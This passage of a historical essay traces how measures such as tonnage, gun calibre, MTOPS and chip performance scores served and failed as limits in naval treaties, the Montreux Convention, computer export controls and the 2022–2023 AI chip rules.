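At the next conference, in December 1935, Japan wanted the same naval strength as Britain and the United States. Both refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without Japan in March 1936. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, sets no national totals but limits the size and guns of each kind of ship more tightly. It lowered the maximum displacement of a carrier from 27,000 tons to 23,000 and limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches.

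Having learned from the treaty cruisers, the negotiators of the 1936 treaty banned new capital ships of the ordinary kind below 17,500 tons until 1943, which left a gap between 10,000 and 17,500 tons. Without that gap, a navy could have built a capital ship slightly above 10,000 tons to overpower every cruiser. The treaty put small ships with very large guns in a separate subclass. It also stopped the construction of cruisers with 8-inch guns and limited other new cruisers to 8,000 tons, although a country that felt threatened by other navies' cruisers could return to the old maximum. A convention on the Turkish Straits signed later that year reused these definitions.

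Governments also agreed to give one another far more information. At least four months before starting work on a ship, a government had to report the ship's planned speed, engine power, guns and approximate number of aircraft. Britain agreed to share such figures with other navies in confidence, fourteen years after the Admiralty had refused to tell Parliament how many aircraft a carrier could hold. Governments still set no limit on the number of aircraft a ship could carry.

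The most unusual part of the treaty was its "escalator clause", which allowed the limits to rise if a country outside the treaty built bigger ships. It worked in steps:

1. A government that considered itself threatened told the other members which limit it meant to exceed, by how much and why.
2. The members consulted one another and tried to keep the change small.
3. After three months, each of them could exceed the limits, unless they had agreed otherwise.

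The 1930 treaty had a simpler version for smaller warships. One country could increase its tonnage in response to a country outside the treaty, and the other members could then increase theirs in proportion.

A separate clause would raise the limit on gun calibre from 14 to 16 inches if any country that had signed the 1922 treaty failed to accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain needed new battleships sooner and had already committed to 14-inch guns for its King George V class. The site Navy General Board describes the combination of 14-inch guns and 35,000 tons as the main problem in British battleship design in 1936.

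In 1938 Japan refused to say what it was building. The three treaty members used the escalator clause and, after three months of consultation, raised the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the Yamato, which exceeded even the new limit, displacing more than 60,000 tons and carrying 18-inch guns.

The clause worked much faster than the Royal Navy's reforms had, because the members had agreed in advance how to change the numbers. But only ships that exceeded the limits on tonnage and guns could trigger it, so it would not take effect if carriers became more powerful without getting heavier.

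### How many aircraft fit on a deck

Carriers became more powerful at the same weight, partly because crews found better ways to handle aircraft. On early British carriers, the crew took each aircraft down to the hangar by lift before the next one landed. This was slow, and it limited a ship to as many aircraft as its hangar could hold.

American crews stretched a barrier of wires across the middle of the deck to protect parked aircraft if the next one to land failed to stop. After each aircraft landed behind the barrier, the crew lowered the wires, pushed the aircraft to the front and raised the wires again. After the last landing, they moved all the aircraft to the back of the deck, ready to take off again. Captain Joseph Reeves, who took charge of the American carrier aircraft in 1925, used deck parking to raise the number of aircraft on the Langley, a converted coal ship, from about a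 dozen to around forty within a few years, while the ship's displacement hardly changed.

Deck parking also affected how quickly a carrier could attack. Aircraft waiting at the back of the deck needed a clear run to take off, which limited how many could launch in one group. Nothing could land while they waited. A captain had to plan the day as a cycle of arranging aircraft, launching them, clearing the deck and landing them again. A carrier with many aircraft but a slow crew might send them out in small groups or be caught with its deck full.

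British designers expected their carriers to fight in the North Sea and the Mediterranean, within reach of land-based bombers, so they gave HMS Illustrious a flight deck with three inches of armour. That much weight so high in the ship left room for only one hangar. American designers put the armour lower down and built a light wooden flight deck above a large, open hangar.

Tonnage did not show the difference between these designs. The following figures use standard displacement and approximate numbers of aircraft.

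| Ship | Year of aircraft figure | Displacement | Aircraft | Aircraft per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrious | 1940 | 23,000 tons | 36 | 1.6 |
| Yorktown | 1942 | 19,800 tons | 75 | 3.8 |
| Illustrious | 1944 | 23,000 tons | more than 50 | more than 2.2 |

For each 1,000 tons, the Yorktown had about 2.4 times as many aircraft as the Illustrious did in 1940:

(75 ÷ 19.8) ÷ (36 ÷ 23) ≈ 2.4

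By 1944 the British had also adopted deck parking, and the Illustrious could operate at least 40 percent more aircraft than when it was new. This drift resembles the one that rising algorithmic efficiency causes in AI. Better aircraft also added power that the treaty limits did not measure. By 1942 most American and Japanese carrier aircraft were metal monoplanes that could carry heavier bombs much farther than the biplanes of the 1920s.

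The number of aircraft would have been a better measure than tonnage, but it would not have accounted for speed or protection. The Ranger was designed for about 75 aircraft on only 14,500 tons, more per ton than the Yorktown, but it was slower and poorly protected, and the navy kept it out of the carrier battles in the Pacific. The armour on the Illustrious helped it survive several hits by German dive bombers near Malta in January 1941, although repairs took most of the year.

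### From Taranto to Midway

The first major success for carriers came on the night of 11 November 1940. The Illustrious sent 21 Swordfish, slow biplanes carrying torpedoes, bombs and flares, to attack the Italian fleet at anchor in Taranto. They put three of Italy's six battleships out of action, one of them permanently. Britain lost two aircraft.

| Battle | Carriers | Carrier aircraft | Main losses |
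|---|---|---|---|
| Taranto, November 1940 | 1 British | 21 in the attack | 3 Italian battleships disabled |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 6 Japanese | about 350 in the attack | all 8 American battleships in harbour sunk or damaged |
| Coral Sea, May 1942 | 2 American, 3 Japanese | about 130 on each side | 1 carrier sunk on each side |
| Midway, June 1942 | 3 American, 4 Japanese | about 230 American, 250 Japanese | 1 American and 4 Japanese carriers sunk |

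Three days after Pearl Harbor, about 85 Japanese aircraft sank the battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse off Malaya. The Japanese lost only a handful of aircraft. The Prince of Wales was a new ship of the King George V class, which Britain had designed to the 1936 limits. Its sinking showed that aircraft could sink a modern battleship that was moving and firing back. Taranto and Pearl Harbor had not shown this, because they were surprise attacks on ships in harbour.

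These aircraft flew from airfields on land, so even a perfect limit on carriers would not have covered them. Only the general limit on aircraft that the experts had rejected in 1921 could have done so.

At the Battle of the Coral Sea the opposing ships never came within sight of one another. A month later, at Midway, American dive bombers caught the Japanese carriers while their crews were arming and refuelling aircraft, and set three of them on fire within minutes. They sank the fourth after its aircraft had crippled the Yorktown. They also sank the Mikuma, one of the Mogami-class cruisers. The Yamato was at sea hundreds of miles behind the Japanese carriers and never came within range of an American ship.

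Midway is a good test of tonnage as a measure of carrier strength. The four Japanese carriers displaced about 108,000 tons in total, including the Akagi and the Kaga, two very large ships converted from unfinished capital ships. The three American carriers came to about 60,000:

108,000 ÷ 60,000 = 1.8

250 ÷ 230 ≈ 1.1

At Midway, Japan had 80 percent more carrier tonnage than the United States but only about 10 percent more carrier aircraft, partly because its carriers had fewer aircraft than usual after months of fighting. The Americans also had more than a hundred aircraft on the island, which gave them the larger total. The number of aircraft doesn't explain the result by itself, because American codebreakers had learned of the Japanese plan and the decisive attack owed a lot to good timing.

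### What guns could still do

Tonnage and gun calibre still mattered after the rise of the carrier. In June 1940 two German battleships found the British carrier Glorious off Norway with no aircraft in the air and sank it with gunfire. In May 1941 an aircraft from the British carrier Ark Royal jammed the rudder of the German battleship Bismarck with a torpedo. British battleships then caught up with the Bismarck and wrecked it.

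Guns were especially important at night, when most carrier aircraft of the time could not fight effectively. In March 1941, off Cape Matapan in Greece, an aircraft from a British carrier stopped the Italian treaty cruiser Pola. Two other treaty cruisers went back to help it after dark, and British battleships destroyed both at close range.

Near Guadalcanal, in the southwest Pacific, Japanese cruisers surprised an Allied force on the night of 9 August 1942, two months after Midway. They used guns and torpedoes to sink four heavy cruisers, again all treaty cruisers. In November the American battleship Washington sank the Japanese battleship Kirishima in another night battle near the island. The Washington had 16-inch guns because Japan had refused the 14-inch limit in 1937. As late as October 1944, six American battleships, five of which had been at Pearl Harbor, helped destroy a Japanese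 force at Surigao Strait in the Philippines.

By 1942, tonnage and gun calibre were poor predictors of which fleet would win a daylight battle on the open ocean, though they were still informative about a night battle in narrow waters. Ranking ships by any single measure, whether tonnage, gun calibre or number of aircraft, would have hidden this difference.

### Politics ended the treaties

Carriers did not bring the treaty system down. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. Its delegates left the last conference in January 1936, almost five years before the carrier attack on Taranto. The historian Roger Dingman, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, attributes the collapse to politics and economics. Japanese admirals who opposed the treaties had driven supporters out of influential positions. Japan had invaded Manchuria and left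 the League of Nations, and it treated equal tonnage as a matter of status. Governments that had wanted to save money in the 1920s now found that building warships could help revive their economies.

The argument over ratios shows how seriously governments still took tonnage. Japanese admirals had wanted a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one, and they resented the 60 percent ratio set for capital ships. The dispute would not have been so bitter if nobody had trusted tonnage as a measure.

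Historians disagree about whether the treaties worked. Naval Gazing calls the 1922 treaty a success because it stopped a building race and cut spending. The treaty was also generous to Japan, allowing it 60 percent of America's capital-ship tonnage when its economy was 18 percent the size of America's. Dingman finds that present-day historians broadly agree the system improved international relations and saved money while political conditions were favourable.

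One of the critics' two complaints is that the treaties left the democracies unprepared for war. Samuel Eliot Morison, an American admiral and historian, thought the United States would have been readier if it had never signed. The introduction to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) also blames the treaties for slowing British and American rearmament in the 1930s. This complaint is about limiting navies at all, so a better measure of naval power would not have answered it.

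The other complaint is about the choice of measure. In the foreword to the same book, the historian Ernest May recalls the political scientist Hedley Bull warning Cold War negotiators that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged navies to develop carriers and submarines. Bull argued that limiting only long-range nuclear missiles might similarly push military effort elsewhere. The U.S. Navy's history site also suggests that the 1922 treaty unintentionally encouraged navies to turn unfinished capital ships into carriers.

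The evidence for such a shift is strongest for cruisers. The treaty froze most battleship construction but put no limit on the number of cruisers, and navies soon competed to build 10,000-ton cruisers. Submarines had no limits until 1930. The evidence is weaker for carriers, because they had limits from the beginning and the United States was slow to use its allowance. At the end of 1934, its carriers in service totaled about 92,000 of the permitted 135,000 tons.

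Another article of the 1922 treaty also contributed to the rise of the carrier. To win Japan's agreement on tonnage, the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of its Pacific islands. American admirals then had to plan a war across the ocean without secure bases along the way. In 1925 the head of the navy, Edward Eberle, recommended modernising battleships, developing submarines with a longer range and relying more on carrier aircraft. Dingman, drawing on the historian John Kuehn, credits these restrictions and tight budgets with making American officers more inventive. In his account, the same treaty left Britain with a superior fleet and made its admirals more conservative.

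## The 1936 ship definitions in the age of missiles

The naval treaties collapsed before the Second World War, but some of their definitions are still in force in the Turkish Straits, the only sea route between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. In July 1936 Turkey, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Japan and several other countries signed the Montreux Convention, which let Turkey fortify the Straits again and set rules for warships passing through them. To classify these warships, the negotiators copied definitions that Britain, France and the United States had agreed in a treaty signed in London four months earlier, and nobody has amended the convention's definitions since.

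### Which ships may pass

Annex II of the convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (1936), defines the ship classes. Three of them matter most here.

| Class | Definition | Right to pass in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Light surface vessel | more than 100 and up to 10,000 tons, with no gun above 8 inches | ships of any country |
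| Capital ship | mainly ships above 10,000 tons or with a gun above 8 inches, but not carriers | Black Sea states only, one ship at a time with up to two destroyers |
| Aircraft carrier | any tonnage, "designed or adapted primarily" to carry and operate aircraft at sea | none mentioned |

The tonnages are standard displacements, which leave out fuel. The lines at 10,000 tons and 8 inches date from the 1922 treaty.

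Foreign warships passing through the Straits at any one time may total no more than nine ships and 15,000 tons. Article 11 exempts the capital ships of Black Sea states from the tonnage limit, which mainly benefited the Soviet Union. Countries outside the Black Sea may together keep up to 30,000 tons of warships there for up to 21 days, and no single country may have more than two-thirds of that tonnage.

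The 30,000-ton limit could rise without a new agreement, but the ship definitions had no such mechanism. If the strongest Black Sea fleet grew by at least 10,000 tons after 1936, the limit would rise by the same amount, up to a maximum of 45,000 tons. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now gives the limit as that maximum.

The negotiators also made an exception on the day they signed. Japan had three old training ships and wanted to send two at a time to ports in the Straits. Any two of them together came to more than 18,000 tons, so the convention treats a pair as 15,000 tons.

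### What missiles did to tonnage and calibre

Calibre was once a fair guide to a ship's striking power. A wider gun fired a heavier shell farther, and only a large ship could bear its weight and recoil. A missile has its own engine, so a small vessel can launch a very powerful one. In October 1967 Egyptian boats at Port Said sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. Each boat weighed less than 70 tons, too light for any class of surface warship in Annex II unless it carried a gun above 8 inches. The convention treats every vessel outside its warship rules as a merchant ship. On a literal reading, a boat like those at Port Said could therefore be a merchant ship, which may pass at any time, or a warship that has no right to pass.

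Larger missile ships fit the definitions but fall into a misleading class. The American cruiser Ticonderoga, which entered service in 1983, displaced about 9,600 tons with full fuel tanks, so its standard displacement was lower.

| Test in the 1936 annex | Ticonderoga | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship: above 10,000 tons | below 9,600 tons | no |
| Capital ship: any gun above 8 inches | two 5-inch guns | no |
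| Aircraft carrier: primarily for operating aircraft | two helicopters | no |
| Minor war vessel: up to 2,000 tons, 20 knots at most, no torpedoes | too heavy, too fast, has torpedoes | no |
| Auxiliary: not built as a fighting ship | built to fight | no |
| Light surface vessel: up to 10,000 tons, no gun above 8 inches | within both limits | yes |
| Subclass: above 3,000 tons, no gun above 6.1 inches | within both limits | yes |

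By these tests the Ticonderoga belongs with the light cruisers of the 1930s, but none of the tests covers its main weapons, which were missiles. It had room for 88 missiles in the magazines below its two main launchers, and it carried eight Harpoon missiles that could hit a ship more than 60 miles away, compared with about 17 miles for the 8-inch guns of a treaty cruiser. Because it counts as a light surface vessel, a ship of this class may enter the Black Sea whatever country it belongs to, and the Ticonderoga's sister ship Yorktown did so in 1986 and 1988.

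The definitions can also bar a missile ship while letting a more capable one through. Around 1960 the United States Navy converted three heavy cruisers from the 1940s into missile ships. According to ibiblio, an online archive, they kept none of their original guns. But each displaced more than 13,000 tons, so they were still capital ships under the convention, and the United States could not have sent them through the straits on an ordinary passage. The Ticonderoga had far better missiles and radar, but it could pass because it was lighter.

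Turkey had to rule on missiles in the 1960s, when American warships entered the Straits carrying anti-submarine missiles about 16.5 inches across. The Soviet Union protested that this was twice the permitted calibre. Turkey replied that a missile was not a gun, and that the convention could not have restricted a weapon that did not exist in 1936. This was a reasonable reading of the text, and it meant that the convention's definitions did not measure the power a ship gained from its missiles.

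### The cruiser gap

Labels caused a separate confusion in the 1970s. The United States Navy called its large missile escorts "frigates", a word most navies used for smaller ships, while the Soviet navy called ships of similar size cruisers. A comparison from about 1974 gave the Americans 6 cruisers and the Soviet Union 19, and there was talk in Washington of a "cruiser gap". The same comparison left out 21 American frigates that were at least as large as most of the Soviet cruisers. Adding them reverses the gap:

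6 + 21 = 27 American cruisers, against 19 Soviet

On 30 June 1975 the navy reclassified its frigates. According to the Destroyer History Foundation, twelve of the smaller ones became destroyers and the rest became cruisers, numbered 16 to 39. Two of those 24 cruisers were still under construction. Another, the Leahy, displaced only 7,800 tons fully loaded and had no guns larger than 3 inches. According to an account reposted in the USS Sterett Association's *Ship's reclassification from DLG to CG took place on 30 June 1975*, the change eliminated the perceived gap. The same account says the Ticonderoga class was classified as destroyers until January 1980, when the navy relabelled it before the first ship was finished.

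Labels accounted for only part of the gap, because the Soviet navy really was building large missile ships quickly. But the politicians who counted cruisers made much the same mistake as those who left carronades out of victory reports.

Navies' new labels made no difference in the Straits, where a ship's class depends mostly on its weight and guns. The exception is the carrier, which the annex defines by its main purpose.

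### The passage of the Kiev

In the early 1970s a Soviet shipyard at Nikolayev, on the Black Sea side of the Straits, built the Kiev, which was half cruiser and half carrier. Froman's *Kiev and the Montreux Convention* (1977) puts the ship at 40,000 tons, with a 600-foot flight deck for helicopters and jets. Its bow held many missile launchers, including eight for cruise missiles that could hit a ship up to 340 miles away, but its largest guns were 3-inch.

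The Soviet navy called the Kiev an "antisubmarine cruiser". The Montreux Convention has no class for cruisers, but it treats a warship of that weight as a capital ship unless it is a carrier. The navy was therefore claiming, in effect, that the Kiev had the same right to pass through the Turkish Straits as a Soviet battleship.

In July 1976 the Soviet navy's journal published an article by a Captain Serkov on the law of the Straits. Knight (1977) reports in *The Kiev and the Turkish Straits* that Serkov argued any ship of a Black Sea state could pass without breaching the letter or spirit of the convention. On 18 July the Kiev sailed through with Turkey's consent. According to Knight, the *New York Times* reported no aircraft on board, while the *Washington Post* reported 25 to 30 warplanes and about as many helicopters.

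Lawyers who thought the passage illegal pointed out that the convention opens the Straits only to certain classes of surface warship, which do not include carriers. If the Kiev had no right to pass, it was because its designers had built it primarily to operate aircraft. Two scholars had thought its weight was the problem, but a *Book Review* in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly* corrects them, noting that Article 11 sets no maximum weight for a single capital ship.

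The other side could reply that no article bans carriers. The ban follows only if the articles are read together with an annex that diplomats had written for a different treaty. In *Soviet Carriers in the Turkish Straits*, a study for the U.S. Naval War College, Miller and Hine (1990) suggest that carriers may have been left out of Article 11 by mistake. Under the annex, a flight deck does not by itself make a ship a carrier, and the Kiev was as heavily armed as a large missile cruiser.

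Some experts found further support in another annex, which counts carriers towards the total tonnage of a Black Sea fleet. This is weak evidence, since a country could build a carrier on the Black Sea and keep it there. Froman, as summarised by Miller and Hine, suggests that the exclusion may even have been deliberate, because in 1936 the Soviet Union had no carriers and did not want foreign ones near its coast. Miller and Hine add that the Soviet choice of label counts against Serkov's argument, because the Soviets would have had little need to avoid the word "carrier" if all their ships had a right to pass.

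The better reading is that aircraft carriers have no right of passage through the Straits. Whether the Kiev was a carrier is less clear, though most Western specialists thought it was after comparing how much of the ship served its aircraft and how much served its other weapons. A definition based on purpose can outlast one based on gun calibre, but someone has to decide what a ship's main purpose is. In the Straits, Turkey made that decision, and it had good reasons to accept the Soviet position that the Kiev was not a carrier.

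### Why nobody reopened the convention

*FYI*, a 1986 Christian Science Monitor article about the Straits, gives a legal and a political reason why Turkey let the Kiev through: the Soviet Union had formally classified the ship as a cruiser, and a dispute might lead to new Soviet demands to revise the convention. After the Second World War the Soviet Union had pressed for a share of control over the Straits, and its threats helped push Turkey into NATO. When NATO officials complained about the Kiev, a senior Turkish diplomat reportedly told them to stop the ship themselves if they cared so much.

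Miller and Hine explain that a new conference would have put Turkey's control of the straits at risk. The convention gives Turkey far more power over foreign warships than most countries have over an international strait. The conference could have gone beyond carriers, and other governments could have used it to demand free passage for every navy. The Soviet Union also had reason to avoid a conference, because the existing limits kept large foreign fleets out of the Black Sea.

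Even NATO had reason to keep the convention, which lets Black Sea states send submarines through the straits only to join their base for the first time or to go for repairs. The Soviet navy therefore had to send submarines to the Mediterranean from the Baltic and the Arctic. Roberts (1982), in *The Turkish Straits and the Soviet Navy in the Mediterranean*, judged that NATO gained more from the convention, and from this rule in particular, than it had lost when the Kiev passed through.

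Some of these motives are inferences by American analysts, but the convention's terms support them. Members may propose amendments every five years. A conference can change the main tonnage limits by a three-quarters majority that includes Turkey and most of the other Black Sea states, but it can change the definitions only unanimously. The unanimity rule alone could explain why the definitions have stayed the same, but not why no member has ended the convention, which any of them has been able to do for about seventy years by giving two years' notice. The members evidently preferred an outdated text to the risks of negotiating a new one.

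The Allies must have known about guided weapons when they wrote their 1947 peace treaty with Italy, because a German aircraft had sunk the Italian battleship Roma with a guided bomb in September 1943. The treaty's *Annex XIII. Definitions* defines a battleship much as the 1922 treaty had defined a capital ship, with the same limits on tonnage and calibre. But it also counts any vessel "designed or fitted to launch self-propelled or guided missiles" as a warship, whatever its displacement. The boats that sank the Eilat would have met that definition. The Ticonderoga would also have been a warship, but not a battleship, because the battleship definition did not mention missiles. The Allies could add the new test easily because they were setting terms for a defeated country.

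Leaving the Montreux definitions unchanged left room for further encroachments. Roberts warned in 1982 that the Kiev might be the first of several, followed by a full-sized carrier and then perhaps by submarines. The carrier turned out to be the 65,000-ton Tbilisi. In 1989, as Miller and Hine recount, *Pravda* retracted an admiral's description of it as an aircraft carrier and called it an "aircraft carrying heavy cruiser". It passed through the straits in December 1991, renamed the Admiral Kuznetsov. Until 2022 Russia also sent submarines from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean, supposedly on their way to repairs in the Baltic, and kept them there for long periods.

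Turkey has been stricter with states outside the Black Sea. According to World Politics Review's *Global Insider*, it admitted an American destroyer during the Crimean crisis of 2014 but said an American carrier could not pass. The Turkish foreign ministry now states that carriers "can in no way pass", even those of Black Sea states. Turkey's decision to let the Kiev through is consistent with that rule only if the Kiev was a cruiser.

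The convention's most important wartime rule depends on a warship's country and home base, not its class or weapons. If Turkey is neutral, the warships of countries at war may generally pass through the straits only to return to their bases. Turkey applied this rule after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and refused entry to three Russian warships based outside the Black Sea.

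## Export limits on computers and chips, 1991 to the present

While the Montreux definitions stayed fixed, American officials raised the export limit on fast computers seven times between 1994 and 2002. The United States requires a licence to sell such machines to certain countries because weapons designers and codebreakers can use them. Controlling these sales was fairly simple for much of the Cold War. Only a few supercomputers existed, and American firms made almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

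In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked for international talks on new supercomputer rules, and the Commerce Department, which issues export licences, began looking for a new definition of a supercomputer. The computer designer Gordon Bell objected in a 1991 magazine column that a definition based on a single performance number might cover many more machines, including workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used.

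The department adopted its number anyway. It was called composite theoretical performance, and its unit was millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's licensing office, sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. Work out how fast each processor can calculate, from the time it takes to add or multiply.
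2. Adjust the result for the length of the numbers the processor handles.
3. Combine the ratings of all the processors, using different methods for those that share memory and those that do not.

Like FLOP per second, MTOPS measured speed rather than a total such as training compute, and that speed was theoretical. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explains that a higher figure meant more raw power but did not show how fast a machine would do a particular job.

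### The limits from 1992 to 2002

In January 1996 the US government stopped using the word "supercomputer" and sorted countries into four tiers. Allies in the first tier could buy anything, while states in the fourth, which Washington accused of supporting terrorism, could buy almost nothing. The most important limits applied to the third tier, about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The figures below come from the government's published rules and from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

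| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | civilian buyers in tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |
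| January 2001 | 85,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |

Over the ten years the number almost doubled annually:

(190,000 ÷ 195)^(1/10) ≈ 1.99

This overstates the change somewhat, because the first two figures define a supercomputer and the others say which machines needed a licence for tier 3. From January 1996, when the basis stays much the same, the average rise was about 72 percent a year:

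(190,000 ÷ 7,000)^(1/6.1) ≈ 1.72

The civilian limit also rose unevenly. It did not change for three and a half years, then rose five times in 31 months.

### Ordinary computers caught up

Bell underestimated the problem when he worried about workstations. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the threshold that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. If the government had kept that threshold, it would have had to license exports of ordinary office computers.

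Officials therefore tried to keep the limit just above what the market offered. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how they chose 28,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell a 6,100-MTOPS processor that autumn and eight-processor machines rated at about 26,000 MTOPS early the next year. The White House set the limit slightly above the rating of those machines.

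This method does not measure danger. A computer that could help design a submarine in 1996 could still do so in 2000, and the government lifted the controls on it because it thought it could no longer keep such machines from anyone. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between the old civilian limit and the new one. The president's report to Congress on the change covered 22 applications.

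The evidence that such computers could not be controlled was sometimes weak. The 1996 increase in the limits relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available everywhere. GAO found no empirical evidence for this conclusion, and found that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. After the new limits took effect, computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. This made the system much easier to run, but exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in China was civilian or military. In the same period, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers.

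### Clusters of cheap machines

A buyer could also get around the limit by linking many small computers into a cluster. By 1999 engineers had used ordinary parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the White House set the following year. In an analysis, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

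GAO concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective because people could build clusters from computers that were each well below the limit. No plausible limit on individual machines would have prevented this. In January 2001 the government cited clusters when it tripled the limit to 85,000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

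According to the Livermore analysis, clusters reached no more than about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. They also took a lot of manual work to run, and some problems cannot be split into parts for separate computers to solve. Government departments disagreed about how much these limitations mattered. The State Department held that clusters had made control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) adds that countries of concern had struggled to build computers of between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS. The 2002 increase in the export limit let them buy these machines.

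### Delay and lobbying

Congress worried that presidents were relaxing the controls too fast. A law passed in November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president could raise the threshold only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

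Because of the wait, the notification level rose later than the licence limit. The licence limit rose to 28,000 immediately in August 2000, but exporters still had to give notice of anything above 12,500 until 26 February 2001, when the notification level also rose to 28,000. By then the licence limit was already 85,000. The notification level rose to 85,000 on 20 March, so the 28,000 level that exporters had waited six months for was in force for 22 days.

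The law also made the controls hard to abandon. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending them because no meaningful standard existed, but the statute obliged him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the statute's computer provisions.

Frequent changes gave the computer industry many chances to lobby. When the Clinton administration announced its first increases in 1993, the new numbers were exactly those lobbyists had sought, according to *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, a press report preserved by Tech Insider. One was a supercomputer definition of 2,000 MTOPS, though Japan, America's partner in the supercomputer rules, would agree only to 1,500.

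The last increase in the limit began with a letter from an industry coalition in August 2001. The president's report then predicted that ten named companies would soon sell computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would come close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO asked all ten and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a computer. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. Industry had good reason to complain in the 1990s, when the limits lagged behind ordinary products, but by 2002 the government was raising the limit to allow for machines that hardly anyone was selling.

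### A new unit in 2006

None of these revisions changed the unit, MTOPS, although experts had doubted it for years. The Stanford study suggested in 1995 that it was becoming a poor basis for export controls. By 2000, government and industry specialists agreed that it was out of date, partly because it ignored how quickly data moved between a computer's processors and its memory.

They found it harder to agree on a replacement. One proposal was to count processors, but experts could not agree on what counted as a processor. Another was to time computers on a standard test called Linpack, but some in the industry thought designers would find ways around any test. A third was to require a licence for any machine fast enough to join the Top 500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers. That limit would have risen automatically as computers improved.

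In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, chose a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, to replace MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why. MTOPS counted calculations with short numbers, which cheap processors did well because such calculations helped with video and sound. This could overstate a machine's performance on scientific work by a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary chips from vector computers, which apply one instruction to a series of numbers and were especially useful for military research.

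The new formula counts only calculations with long numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second, and multiplies the speed by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which allowed different raw speeds for the two kinds:

0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector computer

0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion for any other

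An ordinary machine could be three times as fast as a vector machine before it needed a licence. The Royal Navy's 1817 reform did not distinguish between carronades and long guns in this way.

The government changed the unit about ten years after the Stanford study. The new unit fixed the worst fault of the old one, but the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that the weight of 0.3 was a rough approximation. The new limit also went out of date, and in 2016 the government sent Congress another report to raise it, according to the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

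The 2006 rule also revealed that a clause about processing times for licence applications still referred to computers of 500 MTOPS, because officials had repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main limit. A separate control for countries linked to terrorism began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a personal computer chip from the 1980s. The bureau kept that limit but converted it into the new unit.

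### AI chips and the redesigns

In October 2022 the same bureau restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its rule covered a chip that reached two limits at once. One was a processing score, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 was above it:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The other limit, on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second, which the A100 reached exactly. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The company said openly that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Nvidia needed to stay below only one of the two limits, whereas builders of treaty cruisers had to respect both of theirs.

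The bureau responded in October 2023 by dropping the test of data exchange. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 needed one. The bureau also limited performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, the same problem that clusters had posed for earlier limits. The new definitions were complicated enough that the bureau had to correct errors in the October rules less than six months later, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

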